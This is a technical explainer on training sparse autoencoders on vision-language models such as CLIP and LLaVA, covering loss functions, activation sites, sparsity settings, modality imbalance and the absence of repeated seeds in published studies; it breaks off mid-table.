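# Sparse autoencoders on vision-language models: training choices, sparsity sweeps and whether features recur across seeds

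## What does a sparse autoencoder do to a vision-language model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It takes a vector of numbers from inside the larger model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a fixed list of several thousand or more. A feature is one of these directions together with its activation on every input. Researchers label each feature ("crashes", "legal terms") by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, then publish the labelled list as a guide to what the larger model represents. Training adjusts only the SAE's weights, so the larger model does not change. The method spread through research on language models in 2023, and researchers have since applied it to vision-language models, which process images as well as text.

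### Two kinds of vision-language model

Most SAE work on images and text concerns one of two designs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of them, CLIP, a pair of encoders trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. One encoder turns an image into a vector and the other turns a text into a vector. These vectors, called embeddings, have the same number of dimensions, so they can be compared directly. A training batch of N images and their N texts has N² possible image-text pairs, of which N are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) of the correct pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N. After training, a photograph of a dog should lie near the words "a photo of a dog" in the shared embedding space.

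SigLIP, a family of models from Google, keeps this layout but changes the loss. The model learns to classify every pairing of an image with a text in the batch separately, as matching or not matching (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025, *SigLIP 2*).

Such an encoder splits an image into patches and represents each patch with a vector, called an image token. At its basic resolution, a SigLIP 2 encoder divides an image of 256 by 256 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 256 image tokens. It pools them into a single embedding only at the end.

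The second design passes image tokens to a language model, which can then answer questions about the picture. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA this way in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. They multiplied each patch vector from a CLIP encoder by a learned matrix to match the size of the word embeddings in a language model called Vicuna. Vicuna receives these projected image tokens and the user's question as one sequence and generates an answer. They first trained the matrix alone, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the matrix and the language model together, keeping the CLIP encoder frozen throughout. A later version, LLaVA-Next, replaces the matrix with a two-layer network. Some other models bring the image in through cross-attention, extra layers in which text tokens draw on image vectors. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026)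 lists this as the main alternative to projection.

### Activations and the residual stream

The models in these studies are mostly transformers, networks that pass a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has its own vector of numbers, the activation vector. A layer has two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) then transforms each token's vector on its own. The layer adds the output of both steps to the vector it received:

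$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$. This running total is the residual stream, an idea that a Bau Lab course page traces to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer only adds to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting embedding and everything the earlier layers added. The residual stream is therefore a natural place to look for meaningful directions that add together, and many SAEs work on it.

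### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each number in an activation vector is the activation of one neuron. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, which makes it hard to understand a model by reading one neuron at a time. A neuron that responds to only one kind of thing is called monosemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of polysemantic neurons. One, in the vision model Inception v1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the other, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical CLIP neuron as active on objects as different as cellphones and rulers.

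A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its data than it has neurons. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. To represent 10,000 properties in that space, a network must use overlapping directions, so each neuron takes part in many of them. Overlap reduces accuracy because an active direction also produces a weak signal along the directions it overlaps, but the loss is small if few properties are present at once. Most photographs, for example, contain neither a koala nor a hockey stick. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a network may still give each of its most important or frequent properties its own neuron and let only the rest overlap, which would explain why some neurons are easy to interpret.

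Superposition cannot be the whole explanation, though, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. In it, a network has a single on-off neuron, and each input has exactly one of four equally common properties, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts the next word correctly for A but must guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build language models with readable neurons, and this result helped persuade them to decompose ordinary models after training instead.

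If the useful directions outnumber the neurons and few of them are active at a time, we can look for a dictionary, a long list of directions from which a few are enough to rebuild any given activation vector. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more entries than the space has dimensions, and a description that uses only a few entries is sparse. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field, who in the 1990s modelled sensory inputs as sparse sums of elements from an overcomplete set, and to the field of dictionary learning that grew from such work. Classical dictionary learning methods typically search for the best combination afresh for every vector, whereas an SAE computes one in a single pass. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE partly because it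 could handle 8 billion training vectors, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot use.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The basic SAE fits in three lines, given here in nearly the notation of Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

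$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, v_i$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)$$

The input $x$ is one activation vector of $d$ numbers from the larger model. The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ ($d$ numbers) from $x$, multiplies the result by the encoder weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ (a matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns) and adds a second offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ ($n$ numbers). ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The result is the code $f(x)$, a list of $n$ numbers. The $i$-th number, $f_i(x)$, is the activation of feature $i$, and $n$ is the width of the dictionary.

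The second line, the decoder, maps the code back to a vector of $d$ numbers. Column $i$ of the decoder weights $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $v_i$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the offset plus the sum of the decoder directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The first term in the loss is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by the sparsity penalty λ. A larger λ penalizes each unit of activation more, so training leaves more features at zero and the reconstruction gets worse.

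If decoder directions could be any length, training could double their lengths and halve every activation, which would halve the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the activations any sparser. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by fixing the length of every direction at one.

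The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of features active on one input vector, averaged over many inputs. Gradient descent can't penalise L0 directly because a count changes in jumps and has no slope to follow, so the loss penalises the sum of activations instead. Some other types of SAE, such as TopK, drop the penalty and fix the number of active features. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs with about 32,000 features on LLaVA-Next and reached an average L0 of 5.

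### A worked example

Suppose the activation vector is $x = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 0.5)$ and the SAE has four features, with $b_{\text{dec}}$ at zero. The weights below are invented. The "before ReLU" column is each feature's encoder row times $x$, plus the offset.

| Feature | Encoder row | Offset | Before ReLU | Activation | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
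| 2 | (−2, 1, 0) | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |

The code is $(0,\ 0,\ 0.4,\ 2.0)$. Two features are active, so this input counts as 2 in the L0 average. The reconstruction is $0.4 \times (0, 0, 1) + 2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 0.4)$. It differs from the input by 0.1 in the last coordinate, so the squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.1, the loss is $0.01 + 0.1 \times 2.4 = 0.25$.

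The code $(1.2,\ 1.6,\ 0.4,\ 0)$ would give the same reconstruction from features 1, 2 and 3. Its activations add up to 3.2, and its loss is 0.33. The two codes have the same reconstruction error, but the penalty makes the loss lower for the one that uses feature 4.

### What a feature table contains

A trained SAE outputs only numbers, so researchers make a feature table by running a dataset through the model and the SAE, recording which inputs activate each feature most, and adding a label and usually some scores. The rows below come from two published SAEs, with shortened labels.

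| Feature | Model | Label | Label score | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-0002 | Pythia (language only) | letter W, words beginning with it | 0.55 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| 1-0004 | Pythia (language only) | legal terms and court cases | 0.19 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| 1-0001 | Pythia (language only) | actions by or upon something | −0.11 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| CLIP-24K/20652 | CLIP image encoder | accidents and crashes | none | Stevens and colleagues |

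The name in the last row refers to feature 20,652 of an SAE with 24,576 features on CLIP. Stevens and colleagues labelled it by looking at the images that activate it, which show car accidents, plane crashes, cartoon crashes and damaged metal.

Cunningham and colleagues automated the labelling with a procedure from earlier work. A language model receives text samples on which the feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other samples, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A score of −0.11 means the description didn't help with prediction, but the row still has a label, and a reader who skips the score column would assume that label is as good as the others.

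A label also depends on which inputs the labeller saw. Stevens and colleagues searched an SAE on DINOv2, a vision-only model, for a match to a "Brazil" feature they had found in CLIP. One candidate was active on their Brazilian pictures, but its strongest activations in the image collection ImageNet were on lamps.

Describing an SAE feature in a vision-language model requires extra information, such as whether it responds to images, text or both. Papadimitriou and colleagues released VLM-Explore, an online browser for SAEs on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. It shows each feature's top examples, its energy (mean activation over the dataset) and its modality score (the share of that activation that comes from images). A modality score near 1 indicates an image feature, and a score near 0 indicates a text feature. For LLaVA-Next, Rajaram and colleagues asked human raters to describe a feature's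 image examples and text examples separately, and counted the feature as multimodal only if the two descriptions matched.

Whether such features are easier to interpret than neurons depends on the test. Pach and colleagues score a unit by how alike the images that activate it are, with 1 as the maximum. The best neuron in each CLIP layer they examined scored 0.01, while the best feature of a BatchTopK SAE no wider than the layer scored between 0.57 and 0.73. In Rajaram and colleagues' study, human raters found LLaVA-Next's SAE features only slightly more interpretable than its neurons, and both highly interpretable. The two studies used different models and measures. A neuron tends to have some activation on nearly every image, so nearly every pair of images counts towards its score in the first test, which lowers the score to the level of random pairs. A person looking through examples sorted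 by activation strength may still spot a theme. The human ratings are therefore a reason to suspect that the gap between 0.01 and 0.57 overstates the difference in interpretability.

A more basic question is what the rows refer to. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. The loss does not settle this question, because it is low for any set of directions that reconstructs the activations well with little total activation, and more than one set may do so. Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data can produce a different dictionary and therefore a different table. When Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained their SAEs from other seeds, the high-energy features largely reappeared and the rare ones changed drastically, although both kinds look the same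 in a published table.

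## Which activations is the autoencoder trained on, and with what settings?

A dictionary depends on the vectors it is trained on as well as the seed. In a vision-language model, researchers usually take these vectors from one of three sites: the pooled embedding of a whole image or text, the patch tokens inside the vision encoder, or the residual stream of the language model. "An SAE trained on LLaVA" could refer to one trained on the patch tokens or on the residual stream.

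### One vector per image or caption

A CLIP image encoder has a class token (CLS) in addition to its patch tokens, and it doesn't correspond to any patch. The CLS vector gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and a final projection turns it into the image's embedding. Each training vector from this site represents a whole image or, if the researchers also use the text encoder, a whole caption.

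Pach and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on activations from a large CLIP encoder run on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They saved the class token's vector after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 (1,024 numbers each) and after the projection (768 numbers). They trained a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps 20 features active per image on average, and a Matryoshka version of it on each set of vectors. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the input four times, using the first 6.25% of its features, then the first 18.75%, then the first 43.75% and finally all of them. The loss adds up the four errors, which pushes broad features into the first group.

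Features learned from the class token can show which images the encoder groups together. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, tested this with WordNet, a tree of concepts from which ImageNet takes its classes. For each feature, they listed the classes that activate it, found the narrowest WordNet concept containing them all, and calculated the share of that concept's ImageNet classes that the feature covers. At layer 36 of DINOv2's 40 layers, 90 features that respond to more than one class covered their concept completely, including concepts such as whales, warships and woodwind instruments. Because a class token has no position in the image, they needed a separate method, relevancy maps, to find which part of a photograph activated a feature.

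### One vector per patch

Stevens and colleagues trained their autoencoders on patch tokens from layer 11 of two 12-layer encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. Each token is a vector that represents one patch in the context of the whole image. A feature therefore has an activation at every patch position, so researchers can draw its activations as a heat map and edit them locally.

In one experiment, they trained a simple classifier to label each DINOv2 patch by its content, then suppressed a "sand" feature at every patch of a beach scene. Before passing the edited vectors on, they added back the part of each vector that the SAE had not reconstructed, so that any change came from the edit and not from reconstruction error. The labels on the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" or "water", and the other labels stayed much the same.

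A heat map shows where a feature is active, which may not be where the object is, because attention moves information between patches. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. They passed image tokens from three encoders to the language model Gemma-2-2B, selected active features whose labels named an object in the picture, and checked whether the token with the strongest activation lay inside that object's bounding box. It did in 93% of cases for DINOv2, 70% for I-JEPA (another vision-only encoder) and 20% for CLIP. A token chosen at random would also land in the box sometimes, so the CLIP figure is poor. It rises with larger language models, so it does not depend only on the encoder, but a CLIP patch feature labelled "cat" is still weak evidence of where the cat is.

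Pach and colleagues also trained one SAE at this level, on two random tokens per image from layer 22, and inserted it between the CLIP encoder and the language model of LLaVA-1.5. They gave the model a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised the activation of a "pencil" feature on every image token, the poem turned into one about pencils. Kravets and colleagues, who use this method as a baseline, say it trains SAEs on global CLIP tokens, which is true of the SAEs that Pach and colleagues scored for interpretability but not of the one they used to steer LLaVA.

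### One vector per position in the language model

At the third site, each vector represents one position in the language model's input, which may hold an image token or a word from the question or answer. The vector also contains information that attention has brought in from earlier positions. Features here can show how the language model represents images, whether it uses the same directions for images and words, and how either affects the answer.

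Rajaram and colleagues trained five SAEs at this site, one for each of layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of LLaVA-Next 7B. They took the basic ReLU design and its training procedure from earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet, with no major changes. In one demonstration, they activated a water-related feature on all image tokens while the model described a cannon on dry land, and the model added a moat to its description.

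They also tested whether the dictionary contains the directions the model uses for ImageNet classes. For a pair of classes, they subtracted the mean image-token vector of one class from that of the other. Adding this difference to the image tokens changes the model's description of the image. They then approximated the difference with a weighted sum of a few decoder directions, and twenty were enough to steer the model about as well as the original vector. But the weights could be negative, unlike an SAE's activations, so the result concerns the decoder directions more than the activations the SAE assigns to real images.

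The choice of token positions matters as much as the choice of layer. Olson and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE on a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5 and compared the features active on a text prompt, such as "What is a clock?", with those active on the model's response when it described a picture of a clock. The two sets overlapped for nearly every class they examined. Olson and colleagues suggest that the model may map images and text to a shared space, but both sets come from text positions, so the overlap would appear even if the image tokens used entirely separate features. Rajaram and colleagues intervened on the image tokens directly and found that steering vectors derived from text worked no better than random ones.

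In a second exploratory experiment, Olson and colleagues trained one SAE on the output of LLaVA's projector, just before the language model, and another on layer 6. The same main regions of an image were active in both SAEs, and further patches were active at layer 6. Olson and colleagues present both LLaVA experiments as qualitative and preliminary.

### Choosing a layer and a dataset

A layer can hold information that the model no longer uses. Rajaram and colleagues set every image token in LLaVA-Next to zero at one layer at a time and had a language model rate the coherence of the resulting descriptions. This severely reduced coherence in the early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12, apparently because the text tokens already contained the relevant image information by then. Coherence is a lenient measure, since a fluent description can still be wrong, but the result suggests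 that many image-token features at layers 16, 20 and 24 describe information that has little further effect on the answer.

It also weakens one of their checks on the SAEs. When they replaced the image tokens with the SAE's reconstructions, accuracy on three visual question-answering benchmarks fell only slightly. If the model barely uses the image tokens in later layers, even a poor reconstruction there would barely lower accuracy. When they replaced the text tokens as well, accuracy fell to near chance. They attribute this drop to the difference between the captions in the training data and the benchmarks' multiple-choice questions.

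The choice of layer also matters in vision encoders. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on every layer of DINOv2 and found little feature activation in the early layers. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single class or to many unrelated classes, and the number that matched a broader concept grew in later layers.

The dataset limits which features an SAE can learn. Three of the groups used ImageNet, which has no captions and consists mostly of photographs of single objects. Rajaram and colleagues wanted features for both images and text, so they used ShareGPT4V, a set of 1.2 million captioned images. They cite earlier work showing that an SAE's features depend strongly on its training data.

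### How one modality comes to dominate the loss

When a dataset contains both images and text, image tokens can far outnumber text tokens. An encoder that divides a 336×336-pixel image into 14×14-pixel patches produces 576 image tokens, which make up 90% of the sequence if the caption has 64 tokens. The SAE's loss is an average over training vectors, so whichever type of token is more common has more influence on what the dictionary contains.

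In an invented batch of 4,000 vectors of length 1, 3,600 come from image tokens and 400 from text tokens. The dictionary has room for one more feature. An image feature would reduce the squared error on 2% of the image vectors by 0.1 each, and a text feature would do the same for 10% of the text vectors.

| Batch | Error removed by the image feature | Error removed by the text feature |
|---|---|---|
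| 3,600 image and 400 text vectors, all of length 1 | 3,600 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 7.2 | 400 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 4 |
| 2,000 of each, image vectors of length 3 | 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 36 | 2,000 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 20 |

In the first batch, the image feature removes more error than the text feature, although the text feature is five times as common within its own modality. The second batch has equal numbers of image and text vectors, but the image vectors are three times as long. Squared error grows with the square of length, so the same proportional improvement removes nine times as much error from an image vector. The image feature again removes more error, by the same ratio as in the first batch.

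A vector's length also affects how sparse its code is. Tripling the length multiplies the squared error by nine but the activations, and therefore the sparsity penalty, by only three. At the same λ, the penalty is weaker relative to the error for long vectors, so their codes tend to have more active features. BatchTopK has a similar bias without any penalty, because it keeps the largest activations in the batch and long vectors produce larger ones.

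Sampling equal numbers of image and text tokens corrects the imbalance in counts. Rescaling corrects the difference in vector lengths, provided that it is applied to each vector or each modality separately, since scaling the whole dataset by one constant leaves the ratio of lengths unchanged. Equal sampling is still a choice, because neighbouring patches of sky may be nearly identical, while neighbouring words rarely are. Rajaram and colleagues stress the need to balance the two kinds of token and shuffled them together in each batch, but they do not give the ratio. The balance can change which features a dictionary contains, and Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained their SAEs on different mixtures of data to see which features remained.

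### Centring, scaling and the meaning of λ

Activation vectors often share a large common component that carries no information about any individual image. Stevens and colleagues subtracted the mean vector and then scaled every vector to length 1. They also started the decoder offset at the mean of 524,288 random samples, so that the features would not have to learn the average early in training.

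Scaling determines what a value of λ means. Multiply every activation vector by a constant $c$ and let the SAE's activations grow in proportion. The squared error grows by $c^2$ and the sum of activations by $c$:

$$c^2 \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda' c \sum_i f_i(x)$$

This is the old loss multiplied by $c^2$ if $\lambda' = c\lambda$. An SAE trained on vectors ten times as long therefore needs a λ ten times as large to reach the same solution. Stevens and colleagues tried values from 0.0004 to 0.0016, while Rajaram and colleagues used 5. Readers can't tell from these values alone which dictionary is sparser, so a paper that reports λ should also report the scaling and L0.

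### Width, training length and dead features

Researchers usually give an autoencoder's width as an expansion factor, the number of features divided by the number of dimensions in the activations. Rajaram and colleagues used a factor of 8, Stevens and colleagues used 32, and Pach and colleagues used six factors from 1 to 64.

Training length is harder to compare because a count of vectors may include many repeats. Pach and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with 4,096 vectors each, or about 410 million vectors. ImageNet supplies only 1.2 million distinct vectors at one class token per image, so they used each about 340 times. Olson and colleagues also used class tokens but made three passes, or 3.6 million vectors in total, in batches of 64. Stevens and colleagues used 100 million patch vectors in batches of 16,384. ImageNet has over 200 million patches at their resolution, so they could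 draw all 100 million without repeats. Rajaram and colleagues trained for 1.5 billion tokens, or about 366,000 steps.

Some features stop activating during training. With a ReLU encoder, a feature that is zero on every input receives no gradient through its activation, so it tends to stay dead. A strong sparsity penalty at the start makes this more likely because it can push features to zero before they have learned a useful direction. All three groups that used a penalty raised λ gradually from zero. Rajaram and colleagues and Olson and colleagues did so over the first 5% of training, and Stevens and colleagues over the first 500 steps. Olson and colleagues say they did this to avoid dead features.

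An SAE of moderate width can have few dead features. In a Matryoshka SAE with 12,288 features trained on CLIP's final embedding, Pach and colleagues found only 10 that were active on fewer than 16 ImageNet training images. Published tables should include this count, because when many features are dead, the stated width overstates how many the SAE actually uses.

Stevens and colleagues selected λ and the learning rate by inspecting the features that different runs discovered. This is a sensible way to find useful examples, but it makes their dictionaries a biased sample of what training produces.

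### Reusing a language-only SAE

Training and labelling a new SAE is expensive, and many language models already have labelled ones. Whether those work on image tokens depends on the model. Rajaram and colleagues note that SAEs trained only on text had already revealed features in Claude that also respond to images. Kravets and colleagues tested text SAEs on LLaVA-style models built from Gemma-2 and LLaMA-3.1-8B. In the Gemma models, image tokens had high reconstruction error and activated many features in the early layers, and they came to resemble text tokens only in the final layers. This repeats an earlier finding by Venhoff and colleagues. In LLaMA, image tokens did not resemble text tokens at any layer, so the labels of its text SAE are a poor guide to them.

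Their method, VISTA, changes the image tokens to fit the SAE. The vision encoder, the language model and the text SAEs all stay frozen, and training adjusts only the linear projector between the encoder and the language model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{\ell \in M} \lVert \text{SAE}_\ell(e_\ell) - e_\ell \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the answer text. In the second, $e_\ell$ is an image token's vector at layer $\ell$, $\text{SAE}_\ell(e_\ell)$ is its reconstruction by the text SAE for that layer, and $M$ is the set of constrained layers. The projector trains on 595,000 image-text pairs and then on 665,000 visual instruction examples.

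With this constraint, image tokens matched text tokens in reconstruction error and sparsity from the first layer in both LLaMA and Gemma. Kravets and colleagues then took the three most active features at each layer and asked a language model whether at least one label described something in the image. The constraint roughly tripled the success rate for DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B. Edits to chosen patches also worked better. Over 100 images, object replacement scored 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.06 for the same edit with an ordinary projector. General performance fell slightly in the 2-billion-parameter model but improved on most benchmarks for LLaMA.

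These results show that a projector can map images into a space that text features describe. They do not show how an existing LLaVA represents images, because VISTA produces a different model. VISTA also cannot find a visual property for which the text SAE has no feature. Because the dictionary is fixed, a second run from another seed would change the projector but not the list of features.

### Training a second SAE on the first one's features

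Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, change the training data in another way. Their first SAE learns from activations as usual. A second SAE then takes the first one's decoder directions as its inputs and learns to rebuild each of them from a few directions of its own. If the first dictionary has separate features for trucks and jeeps, the second may give them a common "vehicle" parent. Both train together:

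$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}_1(x)] + \alpha\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \lVert v_i - \hat{v}_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2 S(v_i) \Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the ordinary SAE loss, and α sets the weight of the second level. The vector $v_i$ is a decoder direction of the first SAE, $\hat{v}_i$ is the second SAE's reconstruction of it, and $S(v_i)$ is the sum of the second SAE's activations on it. At each step, the second term covers only features active in the current batch.

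The second term depends on $v_i$, so it also pulls the first dictionary's directions towards ones that group well. Zhao and colleagues score each parent by the average similarity between its children, comparing the typical images that activate them. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, full joint training gave the best mean score, 0.78, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 when they blocked some or all of the gradients between the levels, and at most 0.70 when they clustered a finished dictionary instead.

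The median in the same experiment was 0.9999, which is suspiciously high. A truck feature and a jeep feature should respond to images that are similar on average, but not identical. Near-copies of one feature would produce such a score, so some groups may contain duplicates instead of related concepts. The steering results are better evidence that the groups are useful. Editing all the features under one parent inserted the intended concept into Qwen3-VL's answers 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the best single feature and 11% for random ones.

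Zhao and colleagues present SAE++ as a method for multimodal language models, but they train it on language-model activations only for LLaVA-1.5-13B, at layer 39. For Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3, they use activations from the vision encoder, at blocks 23 and 26. Differences in scores between the three models may therefore reflect the training site as well as the model.

### Published configurations

The table lists each paper's settings. Where a paper reports training steps or passes over the data, the number of vectors is the product of its stated settings, with repeated vectors counted each time.

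| Paper | Model and site | Width | Sparsity setting | Data | Training vectors | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14, class token after layers 11, 17, 22, 23 and after projection | 1,024 to 65,536 (768 to 49,152 after projection) | BatchTopK and Matryoshka, k = 20 | ImageNet | 410 million | Not stated |
| Pach and colleagues, steering | CLIP ViT-L/14, two random tokens per image, layer 22 | 65,536 | Matryoshka BatchTopK, k = 20 | ImageNet | 410 million | Not stated |
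| Stevens and colleagues | CLIP and DINOv2 ViT-B, patch tokens, layer 11 | 24,576 | ReLU, λ from 0.0004 to 0.0016 | ImageNet | 100 million | Not stated |
| Olson and colleagues, encoders | DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet, one embedding per image | 8, 16 or 32 times the input | ReLU and Gated, λ from 0.1 to 100; TopK, k from 4 to 256 | ImageNet | 3.6 million | Not stated |
| Olson and colleagues, LLaVA | LLaVA-1.5, projector output, layer 6 and a middle layer | Not stated | ReLU at the middle layer; value not stated | ImageNet (middle layer) | Not stated | Not stated |
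| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-Next 7B, language model layers 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | About 32,000 | ReLU, λ = 5, mean L0 of 5 | ShareGPT4V | 1.5 billion | Not stated |

None of these four papers gives a number of seeds or presents a repeat of the same run in its main text or its account of training. The main texts of Kravets and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues give no number of seeds either, so it is reasonable to assume one run per setting.

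Rajaram and colleagues trained five SAEs, but each is for a different layer, so they are not repeated runs. Pach and colleagues report averages with a ± value, which measures the spread across the features of one SAE, not across runs. Olson and colleagues trained many SAEs, each with a different setting. Without repeated runs at each setting, a difference between any two of them may be partly due to chance.

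## How is the sparsity level set, and what does a sweep change?

An SAE's sparsity setting is either λ, the sparsity penalty, or k, the fixed number of active features. A sweep repeats training at several values of that setting. The setting affects which features the SAE learns as well as how many are active, so two feature tables for the same model can differ because of this setting alone.

### Four types of SAE

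*SAE-V* (2025) also uses the basic ReLU design on multimodal language models, with a penalty on the sum of activations (the L1 penalty) weighted by λ. Researchers pick λ, train the SAE and only then measure L0 by counting the active features.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. The jump at θ has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so training uses an artificial slope in a narrow band around it. The sparsity penalty is closer to counting active features than to summing their activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, use a penalty that sums $\tanh(c\, f_i \lVert v_i \rVert)$ over the features, where $c$ is a constant. Because tanh levels off, a very strong activation is penalized hardly more than a moderate one.

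TopK keeps the k largest values on each input. BatchTopK pools a batch of b inputs and keeps the b × k largest values. Suppose k is 2, one image produces the values 5, 4 and 3, and another produces 2, 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first image and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values overall, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so the first image gets three active features and the second gets one. After training, BatchTopK uses a single fixed threshold instead of selecting values across the batch, so L0 on new data can differ from k.

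| Type | Features that stay active | What a sweep varies | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All with a positive value | λ | Counted after training |
| JumpReLU | Those above their own learned threshold | λ or a target L0 | Counted after training, or close to the target |
| TopK | The k largest on each input | k | k on every input |
| BatchTopK | The b × k largest in a batch of b inputs | k, including fractions | k on average in training |

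### How the L1 penalty shrinks activations

Consider one feature whose decoder direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. Let $a$ be the amount of that direction in the input and $z$ the activation that the SAE assigns to it. The feature's share of the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is at most $\lambda/2$, the loss only rises as $z$ grows from zero, so the best activation is zero.

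With λ = 0.4, an amount of 2 becomes 1.8, an amount of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and an amount of 0.15 becomes 0. Every activation that stays above zero loses the same 0.2, so weak activations lose a larger share of their value. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) lists this effect, called shrinkage or feature suppression, among the known faults of SAEs. Because of it, the activations in a feature table understate how much of each direction the input contains. A property the model always represents weakly, such as a faint texture, may also have no feature at a high λ.

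A penalty on the number of active features leaves the surviving activations at full strength. If each active feature adds λ to the loss whatever its size, and dropping one with activation $a$ adds $a^2$, the loss is lowest when every activation above $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is kept unchanged. TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty, so they don't shrink the surviving activations either.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on DINOv2, a vision-only encoder, using dictionaries of 2,000 features at the same sparsity. The ReLU SAE explained 84% of the variance in the activations, while the other two explained about 90%. Shrinkage probably accounts for part of this gap.

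### Why sparsity merges features

Suppose two properties always occur together, each with size 1, and their directions are at right angles. An SAE with a separate feature for each needs two activations of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the same input equally well with one activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The merged feature therefore gives a lower loss.

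Many pairs of objects usually appear together in photographs, but few always do. Suppose that, among images with a keyboard or a monitor, 80% show both, 10% show only a keyboard and 10% show only a monitor. The table gives the average loss for three possible dictionaries. It leaves out shrinkage, which would lower the totals without changing their order.

| Features in the dictionary | Squared error | Penalty | Loss at λ = 0.1 | Loss at λ = 0.4 |
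|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard; monitor | 0 | 1.8λ | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Merged feature only | 0.1 | 1.27λ | 0.23 | 0.61 |
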